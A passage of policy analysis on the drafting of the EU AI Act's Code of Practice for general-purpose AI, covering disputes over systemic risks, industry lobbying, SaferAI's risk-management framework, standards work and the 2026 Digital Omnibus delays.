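1. The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm, for example to fundamental rights.
3. It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products built on it.

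The letters quote the second part of the definition, which shows that harm to fundamental rights can count as systemic. But a risk must also meet the first part, on which the chairs based their argument, so the letters were wrong to treat the definition as settling the question. What the lawmakers say they intended matters politically, but courts start from the text that Parliament and the Council adopted.

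The chairs' reading depends on what "specific to" means. If it means that only the most advanced models create the risk, few risks would qualify. Even cyber offence would not, since weaker models can also help with cyberattacks. The chairs kept cyber offence on the list, presumably because more capable models can do more damage. If "specific to" means that a risk grows with a model's capabilities, discrimination could qualify as well. CDT cited research finding that larger models could be more prejudiced against speakers of African American English, even though they understood the dialect better. The research covers only one dialect and one kind of bias, but it is the kind of evidence needed to meet the chairs' test.

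The letters are less convincing about sexual abuse images. People can make them with image generators far less capable than the leading models, so it is hard to call the risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. The joint letter also called the third draft's treatment of the disputed risks "a radical change", which was true of discrimination but exaggerated for sexual abuse images, which had never been on the main list.

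Other parts of the Act support the critics better than the definition does. Article 51 lets the Commission place a model in the upper tier because of its impact, even if its capabilities are not among the most advanced. On the chairs' reading, the provider of such a model might have almost nothing to assess. CDT also pointed out that "serious incidents" include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. A company could therefore have to report a breach even though it never had to assess the risk of one. Recital 110 mentions harmful bias and discrimination, though recitals only guide how a law is interpreted.

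CDT and the joint letter both supported their case with the International AI Safety Report, which describes bias, privacy violations and abusive images as established harms. This was awkward for the chairs because one of them, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had also led that report. But the report does not use the Act's definition of systemic risk, so a harm it describes as established is not necessarily a systemic risk under EU law.

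### The Google and Microsoft papers

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl cited identical wording in Google's and Microsoft's confidential lobbying papers as part of their evidence for industry influence. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the companies may have coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association's position.

The matching words do not show that the companies caused any particular change. They sent these papers to governments, not to the chairs, and the chairs could cite the Act's wording as a reason for removing discrimination. Coordination is also normal in lobbying, and the signatories of the joint letter did it too, though publicly, by signing a single text.

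The chairs' notes on the second draft are stronger evidence of industry influence, because in them the chairs acknowledge changing the rules on publication, reporting deadlines and external evaluation in response to providers' concerns. But the notes do not mention Google or Microsoft, or cover the removal of discrimination, which came in the next draft.

### What else changed in the third draft

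The chairs moved toward the non-profits' position on external evaluation, unlike on the risk list. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the safeguards had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft, but welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from independent assessment. CDT also praised the commitment to external assessment, which required a first assessment before release. Industry groups objected that it was burdensome.

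The drafters narrowed the duty to publish. CDT observed that companies would have to publish documents only where this was necessary to assess and reduce systemic risks, which made secrecy the default. CAIDP complained that the transparency rules would require companies to disclose little more than contact details. Hugging Face also regretted the reduced transparency, which it thought would hurt smaller developers and others who depended on the information.

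The chairs also dropped the performance indicators that the second draft had proposed. One would have required a defined unacceptable level for every identified risk. The chairs told participants not to expect indicators in the final code and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Without common indicators, outsiders would find it harder to compare companies.

Consumer groups tried to reverse some of these changes in the last round. *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), by the European consumer organization BEUC, focuses on transparency and the risk list. BEUC welcomed a rule requiring companies to keep their model documentation for ten years after withdrawing a model, but said the draft's shortcomings would harm consumers. It also accepted that there was little room left for substantial changes.

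In the third draft, creators lost several gains they had made in the second. According to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, rights holders could no longer complain directly about the use of their works in training, only about breaches of the code's copyright section. The law firm also found that the third draft narrowed companies' duties to check datasets bought from others.

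In *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, the Swedish rights holders' group Rättighetsalliansen pointed out that companies would have to avoid only those pirate sites that courts or authorities had recognized as such. Court proceedings are slow and new sites appear constantly, so the group expected companies to gain access to almost any book, film or game. The group had an interest in describing the worst case, and companies must also follow copyright law itself. The example still shows that the choice of list can determine what a rule covers.

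Other critics wanted copyright rules that were less restrictive but more open to scrutiny. COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) called the draft "a mixed bag". The association, which defends the public domain and access to culture, particularly disliked that the chairs had made it voluntary for companies to publish a summary of their copyright policy. Bruegel (2025), an economic think tank, accepted bans on pirated training material and on models that reproduce protected works, but found the draft "unnecessarily restrictive" of access to training data. Civil society had no single position on copyright for the chairs to adopt.

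### Did the drafts go beyond the Act?

Companies had complained since the first draft that the chairs were adding duties Parliament and the Council had never approved. Slaughter and May's *AI Act’s new GPAI Code out finally* reported that some industry bodies still saw "serious issues" in the third draft, particularly on copyright, transparency and external assessment.

Their case was strongest on publication, because the Act requires companies to publish only the summary of their training content and requires the AI Office to keep the documentation it receives confidential. The chairs argued that publication would help outside researchers understand and reduce systemic risks while the science was still at an early stage. That is a good argument for openness, but the Act does not expressly require publication.

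The industry could cite recital 114 against mandatory external evaluation, since it allows either internal or external testing. However, Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect "the state of the art", which gave the chairs some basis for requiring outside help when a company's own staff could not test properly for a new danger. Outside evaluation was harder to justify for a company with an excellent internal team.

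The objection is weak against the risk list as a whole, because under Article 56 the code should identify the types of systemic risk. The companies could still dispute individual entries.

The third draft's copyright requirements were arguably weaker than the law's. Slaughter and May noted that the draft required only that companies make "best efforts" to respect some opt-outs, whereas the copyright directive makes the duty absolute. A company training its models in the EU might therefore follow the code and still break copyright law.

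### What the final text restored

The final risk list is a compromise between the second and third drafts. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a company must list possible systemic risks before major decisions, such as a release or a large training run. It draws these from the types in Appendix 1.1, which include risks to fundamental rights, and then decides which are systemic for its model. The four risks from the third draft keep their special status, and companies must always assess them.

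The signatories of the joint letter got much of what they had asked for, but not the automatic assessment of discrimination that the first two drafts had included. A company must look for risks to fundamental rights, but it can still conclude that its model poses no systemic ones. The effect of the change will depend on whether the AI Office questions such conclusions.

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also weakens the argument that rights should be addressed only at product level. The chapter applies to models, but under its principles companies should consider the software that others may foreseeably build with them. For example, OpenAI could hardly consider how a recruitment firm would use its model without thinking about discrimination.

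Appendix 3.5 of the chapter requires independent external evaluators, as the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. A company is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. The Future Society and Interface had wanted only the second exemption.

The Future Society got less of what it asked for on publication requirements. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Either the chairs restored some of these requirements after the joint protest of 4 July, or their presentation on 3 July made the cuts sound larger than they were.

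The final copyright chapter has five measures, down from 11 in the second draft, partly because the chairs merged several rather than removing them. But the chapter has no separate duty to check datasets acquired from others, and publishing a summary of the copyright policy remains voluntary.

Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, defended the result. As Andrews reported, he said that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that providers had "obtained important concessions, so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code".

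### Signatures and leverage

Most of the leading developers signed, including Mistral, which had fought binding rules for foundation models in 2023. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which safety groups had worked on most. It did not sign the copyright chapter, which mattered most to creators.

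The joint letter had warned in the spring that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". There are good reasons to believe this. A voluntary code without the main companies would have embarrassed the Commission, and Slaughter and May reported that large providers had said they would not sign the second draft. The next draft weakened the duties on publication and copyright and shortened the risk list.

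The third draft strengthened external evaluation despite companies' objections, and the final text kept that change and restored some attention to fundamental rights. Before the third draft appeared, Meta had announced that it would not sign, and the concessions to companies did not change its decision. Companies that refused to sign were still bound by the Act.

Legal caution could also explain some of these changes. Companies disliked publishing their safety reports, but the Act also gave the chairs little basis for requiring publication, so the weaker publication duty is poor evidence of the companies' influence. Copyright is a better test because the Act expressly requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and the directive on opt-outs favors rights holders. The chairs still reduced creators' right to complain and the duty to check datasets. Company pressure explains those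 cuts better than legal doubts do, although the chairs also said they wanted a simpler text.

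## Turning risk management into code text: SaferAI and others

SaferAI concentrated on what a company should do once it has identified a danger, rather than on the dispute over which dangers the code should require companies to assess. It argues that AI developers should manage risk as the aviation and nuclear industries do, by setting a tolerable level in advance and showing that they stay below it.

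In February 2025, a month before the third draft of the code, SaferAI published *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. In it, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues criticized AI companies' safety policies for not defining how much risk was tolerable. The US aviation regulator, by contrast, requires failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which is about once in 114,000 years for a single plane in the air around the clock. AI companies had no comparable figure at the time.

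### SaferAI's framework

The framework has four steps:

1. Identify the risks. The developer starts from published research and can leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply. Its own staff and outside testers also look for dangers that nobody has listed. The developer then writes scenarios that trace, step by step, how the model could lead to harm.
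2. Set a tolerable level of risk and measure against it. The level combines the probability of harm with its severity. "Key risk indicators" measure how dangerous the model is, for instance by its score on a test of hacking skills. "Key control indicators" measure how well the safeguards work, for instance by how often users get around them.
3. Reduce the risk. The developer protects the model against theft and filters what users ask and receive. Once a model is capable of serious harm, the developer also needs positive evidence that it won't cause any. Campos and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could yet provide such evidence with high confidence.
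4. Assign responsibility. A senior manager answers for each risk, and a separate risk officer advises and challenges these managers. The board oversees them, and auditors check that the process works.

SaferAI wants developers to do most of this before the final training run. Good security takes a long time to build, and commercial pressure to compromise grows as release approaches. Developers can roughly predict a model's capabilities from the computing power and data they plan to use, so they can prepare the safeguards early and check the forecast during training.

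### From a tolerable level to thresholds

Campos and colleagues illustrate the second step with a fictional rule. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, its developer needs "security level 3", roughly enough to keep out thieves who don't work for a state. The aim is to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

The paper gives no calculation to support this rule. The table shows how such a calculation could work, using invented probabilities that criminals steal a model and use it to attack a large company.

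| Cybench score and security | Chance of theft in a year | Chance that the attack then succeeds | Chance that it costs $500 million or more | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, basic security | 20% | 10% | 25% | 0.5% |
| 60%, basic security | 20% | 20% | 25% | 1% |
| 80%, basic security | 20% | 40% | 25% | 2% |
| 80%, security level 3 | 5% | 40% | 25% | 0.5% |

The yearly risk is the product of the three chances. With basic security, it reaches the limit when the model scores 60%, so that score is the danger threshold. At a score of 80%, the developer has to reduce the chance of theft to below 10%, because 10% × 40% × 25% = 1%. Security level 3 meets this safeguard threshold. If a later model raised the attackers' chance of success to 80%, security level 3 would no longer be enough, and the framework would require the developer to halt development until it had better protection.

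The chance of a successful attack is the hardest figure to estimate. SaferAI suggests asking experts, for example, which task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large American company by 10 percentage points. Scores on a test built from such tasks would relate more clearly to real attacks than ordinary benchmark scores do.

### How the final chapter compares

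The code's safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, follows much the same sequence:

| Step | SaferAI's framework | Final chapter | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written record | Up-to-date register of risks, owners and safeguards | Safety framework, sent unredacted to the AI Office and reviewed at least once a year | Stronger |
| Identification | Known risks and open-ended testing | Four fixed risks, a search for others, and open-ended testing | Matches |
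| Analysis | Scenarios, with probabilities for their steps | Scenarios and "state-of-the-art" risk modeling | Mostly matches |
| Estimate | Probability and severity, preferably in numbers | Probability and severity, but a label such as "moderate" is enough | Weaker |
| Tolerable level | A number, ideally set by regulators | Criteria that each company sets and justifies | No numerical limit |
| Danger thresholds | Measurable, mostly based on capabilities | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, with some exceptions | Mostly matches |
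| Safeguard thresholds | A measurable target for each danger threshold | A general description of the safeguards needed at each tier | Weaker |
| Decision to stop | Halt development if safeguards fall short | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin | Matches |
| Responsibility | Risk owners, risk officer, board and auditors | Four corresponding responsibilities | Matches |
| Incidents | Report to regulators or industry bodies | Report to the AI Office by fixed deadlines | Stronger |

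SaferAI and the code differ most on who decides how much risk is too much. SaferAI thinks regulators should set the limit through a democratic process, with companies setting their own only until then. The code leaves the decision to each company. In the worked example, a company could set a tier at 60% on Cybench, call the remaining risk "moderate" and explain why it considers that acceptable, without mentioning 1% or $500 million. The AI Office could question the explanation but would have no agreed number to compare it with.

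The chapter's security requirements come closer to a measurable safeguard. A company must say which attackers it intends to stop, and these must include insiders and criminal groups. The chapter describes the outside attackers as comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk given the month after publication, Campos (2025) read this as essentially security level 3 and doubted that companies would reach it by mid-2026.

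In some respects the chapter is more demanding than SaferAI's framework. A company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. Its report to the AI Office must include at least five random examples from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can check the tests without receiving all the data. It must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a major cybersecurity breach within 5, a death within 10, and other serious harm within 15 days.

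SaferAI worried about two omissions from the code. Campos called the missing whistleblower duties one of the code's biggest failures and guessed that companies had pushed for their removal. His colleague Henry Papadatos described the other omission in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The code does not cover models that a company uses only for its own research, because the company never places them on the EU market. Papadatos considered this a crucial gap in addressing loss of control, because a model can become dangerous inside a company before anyone sells it.

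### Where else the ideas came from

The chairs could have arrived at similar ideas without SaferAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published safety policies, and 13 more developers had promised to publish theirs at the Seoul summit in May 2024. International standards such as ISO/IEC 23894 covered AI risk management, and banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors. The chairs also had their own expertise. Campos described the nine who wrote this chapter as experts in AI risk management, and mentioned Matthias Samwald's research on evaluations and Daniel Privitera's on risk management.

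SaferAI's paper also came too late to have shaped the code's basic design. The first draft, in November 2024, already required safety frameworks, and the second proposed defining an unacceptable level for every identified risk. SaferAI may have influenced the details, since Papadatos commented on the drafts, but those comments are confidential. The chairs left out the most distinctive part of its framework, a numerical tolerance that determines the thresholds for both danger and safeguards. Campos did not claim credit for the code in his talk, saying instead that it had "largely improved upon" his group's framework.

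### A survey of experts on 27 measures

The Future of Life Institute and its co-authors approached the same problem by asking experts which measures would work. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons and discrimination to take a survey. The 76 who answered rated how well each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and bias. They also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together.

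Eight measures did best overall. The ranges below run from the kind of risk with the least agreement to the one with the most.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work | In the final chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% | Required for serious incidents |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Required |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 62–87% | Required, with exemptions |
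| Outside assessment of the company's testing | 63–83% | Only "as appropriate" |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | Only as an example of a healthy risk culture |
| Risk committees, risk officers and internal audit | 59–79% | Required in substance, but companies can choose the structure |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | 51–84% | One of several suggested safeguards |
| Intolerable thresholds set by a third party | 51–78% | Companies set their own |

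At least 91% of the experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. This is weak evidence about what companies can do in practice, because only about six respondents worked in industry. Respondents may also have been more worried about AI than the experts who did not answer. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it, so the ratings don't show how a measure would work with an understaffed AI Office.

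The paper is dated 14 November 2024, the day the first draft came out, and appeared in December, so it could inform only the later drafts. It gave the institute evidence for external evaluation. One co-author, Rishi Bommasani, also helped draft the code, but according to the paper, the study was unrelated to that work. Experts supported whistleblower protection and thresholds set by an outside body, but their support was not enough to secure either.

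### SaferAI's company ratings

SaferAI also uses its framework to grade companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 published safety policies on 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining a tolerable level of risk, and most scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

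These scores measure how closely a company's document resembles SaferAI's ideal, so a careful company with a short policy would score badly and a careless one could score well by promising a lot. SaferAI also had a possible conflict of interest, because it had helped write the policy of G42, one of the 12 companies. But it published its reasons for all 780 scores, so others can check them for favoritism.

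The ratings are some evidence against the complaint that better risk management is impractical. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 companies would score 54%, three times the median. On governance alone it would score 75%, which suggests that committees, risk officers and audits are easier to borrow from other industries than methods for measuring AI risk.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. Campos gave the example of Anthropic, which stopped requiring protection against insiders at one of its security levels ten days before releasing a model. Anthropic said it had changed its view of the risk, but Campos suspected that the protection was too hard to build in time. The code would make such a change harder, because it covers insider threats and requires companies to record how and why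 they update their frameworks.

### Can companies put a number on the risk?

The worked example shows why a numerical tolerance for AI is hard to apply. Aviation regulators have decades of accident records, while nobody has comparable data on criminals using stolen models. Small errors also matter because the calculation multiplies its estimates together. If the chance of heavy damage were 75% instead of 25%, the risk in the last row would be 1.5%, above the limit. Campos and colleagues concede in a footnote that linking capabilities to risk in numbers "remains challenging". Papadatos later accepted that regulators could not easily define thresholds for every risk while AI risk management was so new.

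SaferAI proposes that companies start with rougher numbers. A company could describe a harmful event and limit its probability without estimating the cost. The paper's example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A company could also give a range, such as a 1–10% chance that someone misuses its model to kill more than a thousand people. Campos said that some companies had probably made such estimates but did not publish them because they would look bad. Any company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, but outsiders can challenge that level only if the company writes it down.

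This is a good argument for requiring estimates, which the code does. It is a weaker argument for exact thresholds, because an estimate of 1–10% cannot show that the risk is below 5%. A limit for each company also does not limit the industry's total risk. If ten companies each ran an independent 1% risk every year, the yearly chance of at least one disaster would be almost 10%. Only a public authority could divide a total limit among competitors.

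### Were the duties too detailed?

Companies worried more about too much detail than about missing numbers. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called some provisions "overly complex, inflexible" and argued that they would use up limited risk management resources without clear benefits. The concern is reasonable, because the same specialists may have to both fill in the forms and study the dangerous models.

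The chairs had already given companies more freedom. LexisNexis (2025) described the third draft as a move from prescriptive rules to expected results. Campos defended this approach in the final text. Companies can choose their own methods, but each detailed measure serves a broader commitment to keep risks acceptable, which makes it harder to follow the wording while defeating its purpose. A company that has shown its largest model to be safe also has to do much less for similar but weaker models.

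The disadvantage is that the AI Office has to judge whether each company's method is good enough. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often wrote "may consider" or "as appropriate" in their policies, which makes it hard to show that they broke a promise. The word "appropriate" also appears throughout the code's chapter.

The rules on responsibility offer a way around this problem. Companies can organize themselves as they like, but the chapter describes one arrangement in detail, and a company that uses it is presumed to comply. That arrangement includes a board committee to oversee risk and an executive who monitors risk but does not run research or products.

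### The standards committee

Harmonized standards could eventually matter more than the code because following them creates a presumption of compliance, which following the code does not. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the standards now in development are for high-risk AI systems. The ten-person recruitment firm would use them for its own product, but OpenAI could not use them in place of the code.

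Like the code, JTC 21's draft standard on risk management leaves companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. It requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*. SaferAI took part in the committee's work, and its representatives attended the November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen as members of their national delegations, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). This may have given them a way to influence a vote, because national delegations can vote on standards and the officially recognized civil society organizations cannot.

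Companies dominate the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 participants, of whom 78 worked for companies or consultancies, 23 for universities or think tanks, and 13 (9%) for civil society. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries supported the same view, then turned out to "all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly led the German, British and Irish delegations, according to the group's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025).

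The 9% figure is approximate. Corporate Europe Observatory found most of the names through LinkedIn, where consultants have more reason than campaigners to advertise their work, and the Commission put the total at more than 200 experts. In its written reply, the European Commission (2025) said its officials were following the work much more closely than usual and that civil society had more experts in this committee than in those for other safety laws. Corporate Europe Observatory later complained about the process, and the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the Commission's role.

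The balance of members matters because technical definitions can change what a standard protects. Some companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which treats risk as a danger to the organization. A company following it could weigh harm to people's rights against lost profit. The Commission considered this incompatible with the Act, and the European draft now states that it does not address risks to organizations. Experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that the dispute had delayed work on the quality management standard by more than a year. The standard reached a formal vote in 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*.

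### Applying the chapter in 2026

Companies expanded their safety policies as the start of the AI Office's enforcement powers approached. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which reviewed evidence up to 3 June, found fuller policies at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, though these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who makes decisions. The institute had campaigned for strict rules, so its grades are not neutral, but SaferAI had found the same weaknesses a year earlier.

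Several publications were meant to make the chapter's general wording easier to apply. METR (2025) updated its sample company policy, marking which parts come from the code and how METR interprets them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reviewed current practice and unsolved problems at each step. It takes its vocabulary from ISO but counts only measures that reduce harm as mitigation, so insuring against a risk or accepting it does not count.

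The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, focuses on how companies should divide responsibility for risk, the subject of the code's Commitment 8. The Commission considers clarification most necessary there. The paper interprets the wording and purpose of the rules, compares them with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the results into priorities and a detailed checklist. SaferAI had argued for learning from those industries all along. The checklist also restores, as recommendations, some of the detail that companies had resisted during the drafting.

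## Defending the timetable against calls for a pause, 2025–2026

The Commission published the code only 23 days before the duties it explains took effect. By then, trade associations, company heads and the Swedish prime minister had asked the EU to pause the AI Act. Many of them spoke of the Act as a whole, but it applies in stages, and a good reason for delaying one stage may not justify delaying another.

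| Rules | Original date | Date after the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for providers of new general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for models already on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
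| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The ten-person firm with a recruitment tool depends on two of these dates. If it uses a model released after August 2025, OpenAI already has to tell it what the model can and cannot do. The firm's own duties toward job applicants were to begin a year later. If only OpenAI's duties had been delayed, the firm would have had to meet the high-risk rules without its supplier's help. Delaying only the firm's duties gives it more time but makes applicants wait longer for protection.

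### The case for a pause

In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code as then drafted. The Mission objected to the code's content, but abandoning the code would also have strengthened the case for delay, because companies would have had duties and no agreed way to meet them.

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June, describing the rules as confusing because they would apply before common standards existed. In the same week CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Apple, asked EU leaders for a pause, saying that important guidance was still missing.

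The best-known appeal came on 3 July from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition. More than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the duties for general-purpose models, due the following month, and on the high-risk rules due in August 2026. They complained that EU rules were unclear and overlapping, and wanted time for companies to prepare and for the law to be simplified.

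Kristersson's argument was strong for high-risk systems. A small firm that has to prove its product is accurate and robust needs to know how authorities will measure both, and the standards committee had not finished that work. Companies were partly responsible for the delay, since their push for a rival international standard had held up one of the main European ones.

The missing guidance for general-purpose models arrived in July 2025 as the code, the guidelines and a template for the training summary. The complaint was fair, because companies could not reorganize their risk management in three weeks or less. But the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for another year, and providers of older models had two years to comply. Mistral's chief executive signed the appeal for a pause, but the company still signed the code.

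### Replies and the Commission's answer

On 9 July the digital rights network EDRi and about 50 other organizations, academics and experts urged the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act in the name of simplification. The policy research organizations were busy with the code that week. Pour Demain, SaferAI and The Future Society had just protested against cuts to the code's publication duties.

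Lawmakers had also concentrated on the code. Benifei and Artigas's *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), the March protest by the Act's negotiators against the third draft, ended by asking the commissioner to reject, if necessary, any code that failed to protect society against systemic risks. The threat was useful against a weak text, but rejecting the code would have helped the campaign for a pause, because companies could then have made the same complaint about general-purpose models that Kristersson made about high-risk systems.

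The Commission turned down the executives' request within a day. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it would not stop the clock, grant a grace period or pause the Act, because the dates were in the law. Virkkunen had been less definite a month earlier, when she told ministers she would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were late.

Regnier was right about general-purpose models, at least formally. In practice, the AI Office supervised providers gently in the first year. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of such models in the EU, described its supervision as very cooperative. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he calls the start of enforcement in August 2026 "the end of the grace period". On high-risk systems, the Commission changed its position within five months.

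### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The original proposal tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

CeSIA, which works mainly on the safety of advanced AI, disputed the reason for the delay. Its paper *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* pointed out that Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write temporary "common specifications" when standards are missing. CeSIA also feared that one postponement would encourage requests for more. Article 41 was no quick solution by November, because specifications take time to write and need the approval of member states. But the Commission could have started in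 the spring, when the standards had been due.

Rights groups also objected to the procedure. The open letter that Amnesty International published before the trilogue called the omnibus "procedurally deeply flawed" because it went well beyond the technical changes the Commission had announced. Another group of 35 organizations and researchers complained that, seven months after applications closed, the Commission had still not set up the Advisory Forum, which was meant to give civil society a formal voice. According to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, they complained that the Commission had instead tested its ideas in "Reality Checks" with a small group drawn mostly from industry.

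Parliament and the Council failed to reach a deal in April 2026 after hours of talks. The same issue of the newsletter, which relies on press reports, describes a dispute over machinery and medical devices. The center-right in Parliament, with Germany's support, wanted makers of these products to follow the laws for their own sectors instead of the AI Act. The center-left and several governments refused. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had called the EU's rules a "corset" on industrial AI, but part of his coalition disagreed. The day before the talks, the Social Democrats in Germany's parliament wrote to their colleagues in Brussels, under the heading "VERY URGENT!", asking them to resist the change.

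The breakdown put pressure on both sides because, without a new law, the high-risk rules would apply from 2 August, with or without standards. The negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), gives the need for standards and support as the reason for the new deadlines. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

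The Commission had proposed to amend the AI Act and the EU's aviation safety law. The final compromise, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also amends the machinery regulation, a concession to the machinery industry. It does not amend the medical devices regulation.

The omnibus therefore gave companies 16 more months for high-risk uses and 12 more for regulated products. It also made the law stricter in one respect, by prohibiting two more practices from December 2026. Providers of general-purpose models got no extra time, and the main change for those models was that the Commission lost its power to give a code general validity. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, describes the Act's basic approach as unchanged.

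Some critics wanted much more. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thought the Act required too much of high-risk systems and that the EU had only gained time. If she is right about the requirements, the same dispute will return as December 2027 approaches.

### Why the dates for models survived

The general-purpose rules applied on time, as the policy groups wanted. CeSIA and the rights groups also tried to keep the dates for the high-risk rules, but failed. Advocacy alone can't explain why the same institutions accepted one request and rejected the other.

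The Commission's own interests partly explain why it did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. When it published the omnibus, those duties had applied for more than three months and most leading developers had signed the code. Postponement would have released companies from rules already in force, just after the AI Office had spent almost a year organizing a way to meet them. The Commission's reason for delaying the high-risk rules, the lack of standards, also applied much less to general-purpose models.

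Industry's priorities had changed too. In July 2025 the executives had asked for both delays, but by April 2026 Germany and the center-right were fighting over machinery and medical devices. A manufacturer that buys its AI from OpenAI or Mistral had little to gain from postponing its supplier's duties, because they require the supplier to give it information it needs. Model developers had the most to gain, but many had already committed to the code.

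Alarm over new models is a less likely cause than it might seem, because the Commission had left the dates for models out of its proposal five months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic decided not to release the model generally because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Parliament's internal market committee invited the company to a hearing with Virkkunen and the head of the AI Office. Mythos may have discouraged negotiators from reopening the subject. The hacking incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed at the end of July came too late to affect the text, since the presidents of Parliament and the Council had signed it on 8 July.

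Pour Demain's Jimmy Farrell used Anthropic's model Mythos to argue for the EU's approach. According to the newsletter's summary of his article, tests by the British government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network. The institute published its tests within six days, but it relied on Anthropic's goodwill. Farrell noted that the AI Act covers risks from a model's whole life, including training, if its developer plans to sell it in the EU. He wanted to combine British technical skill with the EU's legal powers. That was a good argument for keeping the August date, though at the time the EU also depended on goodwill. Anthropic briefed the Commission on Mythos, but the AI Office could not yet compel the company to hand over anything.

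The policy groups may have helped the timetable most through their earlier work on the code. If the drafting had collapsed in the spring of 2025, which the US government would probably have welcomed, the Commission could have delayed the rules for models for the same reason it gave for delaying those for high-risk systems. But the groups were only a few of the many participants who kept the drafting going, and the Commission had its own reasons to finish the code.

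### The first information requests

On 31 July 2026 the Commission announced that it would begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported this alongside the new high-risk dates, showing that the omnibus had not postponed the whole Act.

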